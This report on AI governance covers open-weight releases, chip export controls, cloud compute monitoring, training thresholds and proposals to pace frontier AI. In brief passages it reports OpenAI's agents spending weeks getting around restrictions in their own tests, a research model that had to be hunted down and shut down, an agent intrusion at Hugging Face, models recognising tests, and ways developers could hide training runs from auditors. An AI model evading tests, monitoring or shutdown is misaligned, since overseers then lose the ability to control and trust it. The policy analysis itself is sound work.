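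Twelve days is long enough for a determined government to act. In June, American users lost access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. But only Moonshot or the Chinese authorities could have completely halted the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. American officials could have asked Hugging Face not to host the files, but Moonshot could then have published them elsewhere.

Someone also has to find the problem in time. If a tester discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model after three months, the developer can still withdraw the model. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, a discovery on the thirteenth day was already too late for that.

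A halt in October would have withheld only part of the model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base had been public since July, so another developer with enough chips and skill could have trained it further.

Moonshot did take one precaution before release. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3, published three months earlier, had scored 33%. The precaution therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48, and the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

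This kind of safeguard probably lasts longer than an instruction to refuse harmful requests. To restore the missing skill, an attacker has to gather suitable data and train the model on it, which takes chips and expertise. The safeguard also affects every copy of the model, which no halt can do. Outsiders can check the published model's score of 81%, but only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%, so they have to trust the company on how much the cut achieved.

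### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months an open model takes to match the level a closed one has reached. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four to seven months behind has a horizon about a half to a quarter as long as the frontier's.

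NIST's CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compares the best American and Chinese models over time. It combines many tests of hacking ability into one score, using a statistical method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, however, the model's score came from a single test of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, whereas the other models' scores also covered other kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's score therefore had a wide range of uncertainty. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American systems, so the gap in hacking may be larger than in general ability.

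Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer on a general measure. Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its release day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. No open model had come so near the top before. But on 9 November, five days after Moonshot published the weights, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis scored at 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models on the firm's separate Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

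The gap therefore depends heavily on the date of the comparison and the test used. An open model can nearly catch up just before the next closed release and be months behind again a week later. A range such as four to seven months is therefore a better basis for policy than any single comparison.

### How long a halt can withhold an ability

Once an open model can do what a halted model does, the halt no longer keeps that ability from anyone with enough chips. Let H be the length of the halt, G the gap between closed and open models, and A the age of the closed model when the halt begins. The time for which the halt withholds the ability is then at most

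W = min(H, G − A)

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release. With open models trailing by four to seven months, the 18-day halt ended long before one was likely to catch up, so the length of the halt (H) determined how long the ban withheld Fable 5's abilities. If the US government had never lifted the order, the ban would have withheld them until an open model caught up (G), or roughly four to seven months.

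Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rough check on the British range. Its weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release, and it scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the index. If Fable 5 scored no higher than Fable 5.1, an open model overtook it in just under five months, well within that range. But the index measures general ability, so it is only weak evidence of the hacking skills that had worried officials.

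Open models may limit how much time a halt gives regulators to write rules. After past disasters, the first major rule took a median of about 14 months. A halt on a newly released hosted model could cover a third to half of that period before an open model caught up, while a halt on a model already on sale for six months might cover almost none of it.

The real limit could be lower, because rival companies' hosted models may already have the same ability, as Anthropic found for the flaw that Amazon reported in June. It could also be higher, because G may depend on access to the halted model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, halting a hosted model also cuts off some of the material that open developers use to catch up, and a long halt would widen the gap. The supply of chips to Chinese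 developers also affects the gap.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Supporters of open release argue that the inability to recall a model is partly a benefit. A hospital or security team that runs its own copy cannot lose access because a foreign government sends the developer a letter, the way customers of Fable 5 did. It can also examine confidential code without sending it to another company, and avoid overcautious safeguards like the classifier Anthropic added in June.

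Cost matters as well. Bright Simons of Imani, a Ghanaian think tank, said that Africans "can't afford very expensive solutions apart from open source" (quoted by Christakis and Raj). A rule against open weights would do the most harm to people who have no say in the American or European laws that impose it.

Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. Epoch AI did not need a developer's permission to test offline whether GLM 5.3 could attack Firefox, and it could publish whatever it found. METR's assessment of Anthropic depended on data the company chose to share and then partly redacted. Customers can test a hosted model too, but they cannot inspect its internals or be sure the developer has not changed it since their last test.

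The argument about defence is less certain. GLM 5.3 built its attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users, and attackers who can do this have an advantage over anyone who updates slowly. A large software company may gain more from an open model than its attackers do, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff probably does not. The UK institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

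Publishing weights later still brings most of the benefits. A researcher who gets them in January instead of November loses two months, but nobody can undo a release that turns out to be dangerous. Collingridge preferred decisions that people can correct later, which would favour a hosted period longer than Moonshot's twelve days, followed by release of the weights if testers find nothing alarming.

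## Chip controls and the concentration of computing power

Running a banned open model still requires chips, and training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of them. Software is easy to copy and hide, but somebody has to design, make, sell and house chips and supply them with electricity. Few companies do these things, so many people hope that governments can regulate frontier AI through those companies.

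Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare computing power, or "compute", with the other inputs to AI: data, algorithms and skilled people. Large-scale training needs a big data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas a published algorithm can't be taken back. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. One or two companies control each of several steps in the chip supply chain.

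How many chips a developer needs depends on the size of the training run. For a run of F operations, the number is

n = F / (u × r × t)

where r is a chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Take 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable figure for a large run. Finishing in 90 days then takes about 32,000 chips. At around $30,000 each, they would cost close to a billion dollars.

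Very few organisations can buy or rent that many chips. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations that develop AI at the frontier. A regulator could therefore watch chip sellers and the owners of large data centres instead of every programmer.

### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Sastry and colleagues' market figures date mostly from 2020 to 2023. The newer figures use different measures, so the two columns below do not show a trend. The newer figures on chip design come from Epoch AI, those on chip manufacture from the market research firm TrendForce, and those on ownership from a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues.

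| Step | Figures in Sastry and colleagues | Figures for 2025 and early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia: over 90% of data-centre graphics chips | Nvidia: over 60% of all AI computing capacity |
| Manufacture | TSMC of Taiwan: about 90% of the most advanced chips made to order (2020) | TSMC: about 70% of all revenue from chips made to order |
| Chip-making machines | ASML of the Netherlands: the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Still ASML |
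| Ownership | A few large cloud providers | Companies own about 80% of AI supercomputing power; about 75% of it is in the United States and 15% in China |

Nvidia's share is lower in the newer column because Epoch AI also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Pilz and colleagues' survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so its shares are approximate.

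As more companies design their own chips, the market stays concentrated but becomes harder to regulate. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so the only outside supplier it needs for a training run is the factory in Taiwan that makes the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) recognised this problem in *Governing Through the Cloud* and argued that a company should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal.

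### Chip controls on China since 2022

The United States has used this concentration to try to keep advanced chips out of China. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls export controls the "toothier part" of American rules on frontier AI. These controls are a good test of whether concentration helps a government act faster, because the Commerce Department already had the legal power to impose them and most of the chips came from one American company.

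The department's rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score multiplies the chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was just as fast but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

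| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | A letter tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China |
| 7 October 2022 | The department publishes the general rule |
| 7 November 2022 | Nvidia confirms that it is selling the A800 |
| March 2023 | Nvidia announces the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links |
| 17 October 2023 | A new rule drops the limit on links, so both chips need a licence |
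| 2024 | Nvidia sells the H20, a slower chip designed to fit the new rule |
| 9 April 2025 | A letter tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence too |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says the government has promised to grant those licences |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell China the faster H200 |
| 13 January 2026 | A rule lets officials approve H200 sales case by case |

The department closed the A800 loophole 344 days after Nvidia confirmed the chip. It restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier rule, 540 days after that rule. Those delays are close to the median of about 14 months between a past disaster and the first major rule that followed, even though the department needed no new statute.

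Officials learned of the chips immediately because Nvidia announced them. Compliance was quick too. The department told Nvidia on 23 October 2023 to comply at once, six days after publishing the rule and more than three weeks before it was due to take effect. Nearly all the delay came from deciding what to do and writing the rule. Officials had to weigh the loss of sales against the benefit to China's developers, and dealing with only one company did not make that choice easier.

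Concentration also made the loophole bigger, because a company that supplies most of a market can restore most of the supply by redesigning one product. The chips it sells before regulators restrict the new design stay in use. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek says it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which had required an export licence for more than a year by then. The final training run took less than two months.

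The changes of 2025 had little to do with speed. In April the government restricted the H20, whose processing score is about half the limit, then later agreed to license it in return for 15% of the revenue. Eight months after the restriction, Trump approved sales of the H200, whose score is more than three times the limit, in return for a 25% share. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the restrictions. When a government acts through a few large companies, those companies also gain a great deal of influence over what it does.

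Another set of export rules, issued by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. According to Caputo, countries in the middle tier, which contained most of the world, could import 50,000 advanced chips before they had to meet demanding security conditions. The Trump administration scrapped the rules in May, two days before companies had to comply. Even if the rules had lasted, 50,000 H100s would have been more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

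### Smuggling

Smugglers have supplied some of the chips that Chinese companies could not buy legally. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

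Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary too widely to show how well enforcement works. If all the chips were H100s, 140,000 would be enough for four training runs of 10^26 operations at once, while 10,000 would take more than nine months to complete one. Smuggled chips also arrive in small batches and go to many buyers, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips connected in one place.

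The controls have still hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best American models in October 2026, on at least one index. This shows that the controls did not keep Chinese companies years behind, but it does not prove that they failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

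### Finding a large training run

Heim and colleagues proposed a way to use the concentration of computing power inside a country, where export controls do not apply. Many AI companies rent computing from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These providers would act as intermediaries between governments and developers, much as banks check for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. They would secure the models on their machines, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules.

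Providers already hold much of the necessary information. They have to bill customers, so they know who is renting which chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues thought that, without reading a customer's code or data, a provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, and to estimate the number of operations.

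The same data cannot show a provider what a model is learning or whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's agents spent weeks in 2026 getting around restrictions in the company's own tests. A provider that looked only at the amount of computing would have seen heavy chip use, which is normal for an AI company.

The US government briefly adopted part of this approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and data centres with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). It also called for cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks and reports to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

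A developer could try to hide a run by disguising it or splitting it among several providers. To make this harder, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company keep a database of every job on its chips, including the chip hours, user and model, for auditors to check. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures.

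If auditors missed 6% of the chips at a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the 60,000 they missed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. The audit could still show whether the company had moved most of its computing from one purpose to another.

### Stopping a run

Once officials know about a training run, they should be able to stop it quickly. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access in minutes, and a run that needs 32,000 connected chips cannot easily move elsewhere. Few other sites have that much spare capacity, and officials could order their owners not to host the run.

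The provider's control is imprecise, however, because it sees jobs and chip hours and may not know which model each job involves. Even OpenAI, which knew its own systems, needed until 29 July to find and shut down the last version of its research model after the July incident. To be sure of stopping the right model, a provider might have to cut off the whole company, including the company's paying customers.

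A stopped run is also easy to resume. Developers regularly save their progress in case hardware fails, so they lose time but little work after a halt. They could copy the saved model abroad and continue there if they found enough chips. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, since AI companies might otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

Sastry and colleagues discuss designing hardware so that a run can be stopped. Several parties might have to approve before a very large cluster could start a run, or chips might need a digital permit that a regulator could refuse to renew. These were ideas for research in 2024, and the paper's 19 contributors disagreed about which would be desirable. A permit system could remove most of the delay in halting runs. It would also create an off switch for a large part of the economy, which a hostile government or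 a hacker might try to use.

### Stopping a finished model

Computing power gives a regulator much less control once a model has been trained. Training Kimi K3 took thousands of chips, but holding its 1.4 terabytes of weights in memory takes about ten H200 chips, plus some extra memory to run it. Even a regulator that can monitor every cluster of 10,000 chips could not monitor every group of ten.

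Sastry and colleagues expected this. They rate a trained model as hard to detect and a data centre's computing power as easy to detect, and they argue that rules on the use of AI need to be combined with rules on its development. Stealing a closed model creates the same problem as publishing an open one.

Running a model for millions of people takes at least as many chips as training it did, and usually the same providers own them. But the government did not need to go through the owners of the chips to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Control over cloud providers would matter more if a developer refused to obey, because officials could then order the provider to switch the model off. The provider might have less reason to resist than the developer.

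### Kaplan's disclosure and the 10^26 threshold

All of this assumes that dangerous models need enormous training runs, but there is reason to doubt that. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outside estimates of the computation used had usually been higher.

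Anthropic's figure is comparable with the laws only if both count the same training. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anthropic's figure also includes training after the initial run, according to a social media clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two therefore match in the main respect.

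Some differences could remain because the EU's count also includes the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which Anthropic may not have counted. It is also unclear how to count the computing behind a model trained partly on a larger model's outputs. The larger model's training made the smaller one possible, but adding it in full to every model trained this way would count the same operations many times.

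Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but SB 53 counts them equally. Two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by about a factor of two, depending on the precision they used.

Anthropic could still fall under the American laws despite Kaplan's disclosure, since a single model above the threshold brings a developer under them and "most" leaves room for a few. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 being above the threshold, and used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. But California requires a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a record-setting Claude below it without a report.

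The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower than the American one, so it probably still covers most of these models. In 2026 it fits the best models better than the American threshold does, though many companies thought it was too low when legislators chose it in 2023.

### How fast efficiency lowers the bar

A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Training a model to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than training AlexNet itself had. The number of operations needed had halved every 16 months.

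Language models have improved faster. Epoch AI's index allowed Ho and colleagues to estimate the rate for general capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training method. They then calculated how quickly b rose among the best models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

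e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that needed 10^26 operations would then need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The table applies this and other estimates to the same starting point, using the earlier assumptions about H100s. The threefold figure comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites earlier work by Ho.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Operations needed after one year | H100s for a 90-day run | Months until 10^25 is enough |
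|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012–2019 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 18,700 | 51 |
| 3 times | Earlier estimate for language models | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 25 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 15 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 13 |
| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, upper end | 2.0 × 10^24 | 640 | 7 |

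Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold gain every year, mostly because the three Llama families give different values of k. The newest family alone implies a 20-fold gain, which they distrust. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. The sixfold figure is the best single estimate, but it is too uncertain for a law to depend on its precise value.

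Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar increases about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this means a capability that requires $1 billion worth of chips this year would require about $130 million worth next year. The paper concludes that a monitoring system must either start by covering far more computing than it needs to or keep expanding.

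On the central estimate, the gap between the EU's threshold and the American one gave legislators only 15 months, much less time than the AI Act took to pass. A threshold set as a fixed number of operations is among the provisions in these laws that AI progress is most likely to make outdated.

### Computing after the initial training

Developers also improve models after initial training, which weakens the link between the size of that training and a model's final capability. According to Anthropic figures reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured text prediction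 on different data, so only comparisons within one company are reliable.

Laws that count reinforcement learning towards a model's training total can deal with this, at least on paper, but they cannot count the computing that the model uses while it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models compute for longer before they answer has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. A customer with a large budget could therefore get more dangerous work out of a model than the developer's tests had revealed, without adding to its training total.

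Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognise. Most of the chips are producing attempts at tasks, which can look to a cloud provider a lot like answering customers' questions. These chips can also be spread across several places, because they exchange far less data than the ones that update the model. Heim and colleagues' method of telling training from ordinary use would need revising for such runs.

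Caputo concluded from the early signs of this shift that laws based on the size of initial training might fail just as risks increased. He expected more companies to reach the frontier by more varied methods, so regulators would no longer have a short list of firms to watch. He was right that the thresholds would work less well over time. But he also suspected that larger initial training runs were close to a limit, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that larger runs still improved models. The number of firms with the best models has also stayed small, contrary to his expectation.

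### Whether computing power still matters

Companies are behaving as if computing power matters to AI progress. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Even Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

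These figures can be reconciled with small training runs because a company uses most of its computing power to serve customers, run experiments and train models it never releases. A final run below 10^26 operations may depend on hundreds of earlier ones from which researchers learned how to make it efficient. The same applies to DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, since the company's published total leaves out its earlier research. Computing power can therefore remain essential to staying at the frontier even as the final run becomes a poor measure of how much a company uses.

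Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and every developer can reach a higher level. The largest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first. A regulator that watches them can learn what smaller developers will be able to do later, though perhaps only months in advance.

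backslashN feared that Kaplan's disclosure was bad news for international agreements based on monitoring chips. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. His numbers are guesses, and if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10^25 in another 15 months. But his example shows how a large monitored cluster can remain necessary for the newest abilities after older ones no longer need it.

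The usual answer to an ageing threshold is to revise it. The European Commission can revise its threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would let US officials only raise theirs, and keeping track of a particular dangerous ability would require lowering it.

Lowering the threshold makes the rule apply to more developers. If the number of chips needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that now takes 32,000 H100s running for 90 days would take about 900 in two years and 150 in three. Universities, medium-sized companies and many criminal groups could afford 150 chips. A regulator that kept lowering its threshold to match would have thousands of parties to watch and would lose the advantage of concentration. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users.

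Legislators could instead define frontier developers by their total spending on AI development, as the FRONTIER Act does for its stricter duties. More efficient algorithms do not weaken this test, because the leading companies spend more each year no matter how little each model costs. The test would keep the best-funded developers under supervision for as long as they remain few, but it would not cover a small company that uses a few hundred chips to reproduce, two years later, an ability that regulators had considered dangerous when only Anthropic or OpenAI had it.

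## Proposals to slow the release of frontier models

Emborg's other way to close the gap was to slow the technology until oversight catches up. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Unlike a pause, pacing lets work continue at a chosen speed.

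### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. METR's measurements support this for Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's index showed no such change. His second reason was the Hugging Face intrusion. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

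He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of that research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan began with outside evaluators, such as METR, who would have ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the evaluator access was a commitment; the rest depended on other companies and governments.

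On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping AI development, and names five principles. According to Parekh, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
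- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would stop the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

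These principles cover internal use, which the June order mostly did not address and the July incident showed to be dangerous. They also go further than the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Parekh describes the combination of testing and thresholds as close to a licence to train. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent officials from making arbitrary, secretive decisions, a concern Anthropic also raised about the June order. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties.

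In September he had also suggested capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. They also avoid a problem with computing caps, which become weaker as training becomes more efficient. However, officials would have to agree on how to measure capability.

### Who backed the call and what they did

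Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay and promised outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Neither reply committed a company to anything. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also approved, and Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax, according to Parekh. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to take part in what *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) calls an "AI OPEC".

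Anthropic has done the most since then. Its embedded evaluators have started work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic has taken two further steps, which news reports sometimes confused. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that he may extend it. Separately, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse.

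He called six weeks "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). At the fast doubling time, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, and he notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic was better placed than most to delay, having released the top-scoring model in November. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community.

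The 14-day wait delays research less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one, two weeks without it would set Anthropic back by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15 days. The average gap between Anthropic's recent large models is shorter than 60 days. A 60-day legal wait could still be running when the next model is ready, unless the law applied only to unusually large improvements.

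Besides its training pauses, OpenAI has begun a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with the testing firm Apollo Research. It has also published data that companies normally keep secret and proposed a limit based on that data.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

The data measure pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. They then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is

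loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about one half.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in November that surprising new abilities come mainly from reducing a model's loss. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a milestone for meeting that condition, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree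 on the next limit.

Loss has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws. More efficient training can bring a model under a compute threshold, but an equally good model still has about the same loss. Kaplan points out that developers can also track loss during training and use it to forecast how strong a model will be. They could then stop before crossing the limit, whereas most capability tests need a finished model.

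Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, however. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, two equally good models might read the same passage and each have negative log probabilities that add up to 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which its rivals do not have.

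Choosing the loss limit would also be difficult. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a company's loss would cross Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old rate. A small error in choosing the limit could therefore remove most of the warning time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a doubt about whether the change is real, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

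### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why he would not rely on loss alone. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, sets out his three objections.

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

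A company can also game the measure at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues, for example, that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would be high.

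Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies might use the delay to find better training methods.

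Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the problems with his idea and had asked for "other measurements". One weakness of Kaplan's additions is that tests of finished models would become less trustworthy if, as Pachocki expects, models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

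Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of the limit, which would allow no lower loss for at least the next few months. They thought it was good but worse than other ways of pacing. They also thought it was harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, since it at least involves a number.

### What a limit agreed in advance can save

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a model for AI, because people choose the stopping point while they are calm rather than during a panic. With such a limit, two of the four parts of regulatory lag, decision and rule-making, happen before the event. Detection only requires reading a measurement, and compliance can start at once.

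OpenAI's safety policy worked somewhat like this when Astra's "Critical" rating triggered the company's earlier commitment to pause. But OpenAI set the limit, measured the model and enforced the rule itself. An industry-wide limit requires someone other than the developer to do at least some of these tasks.

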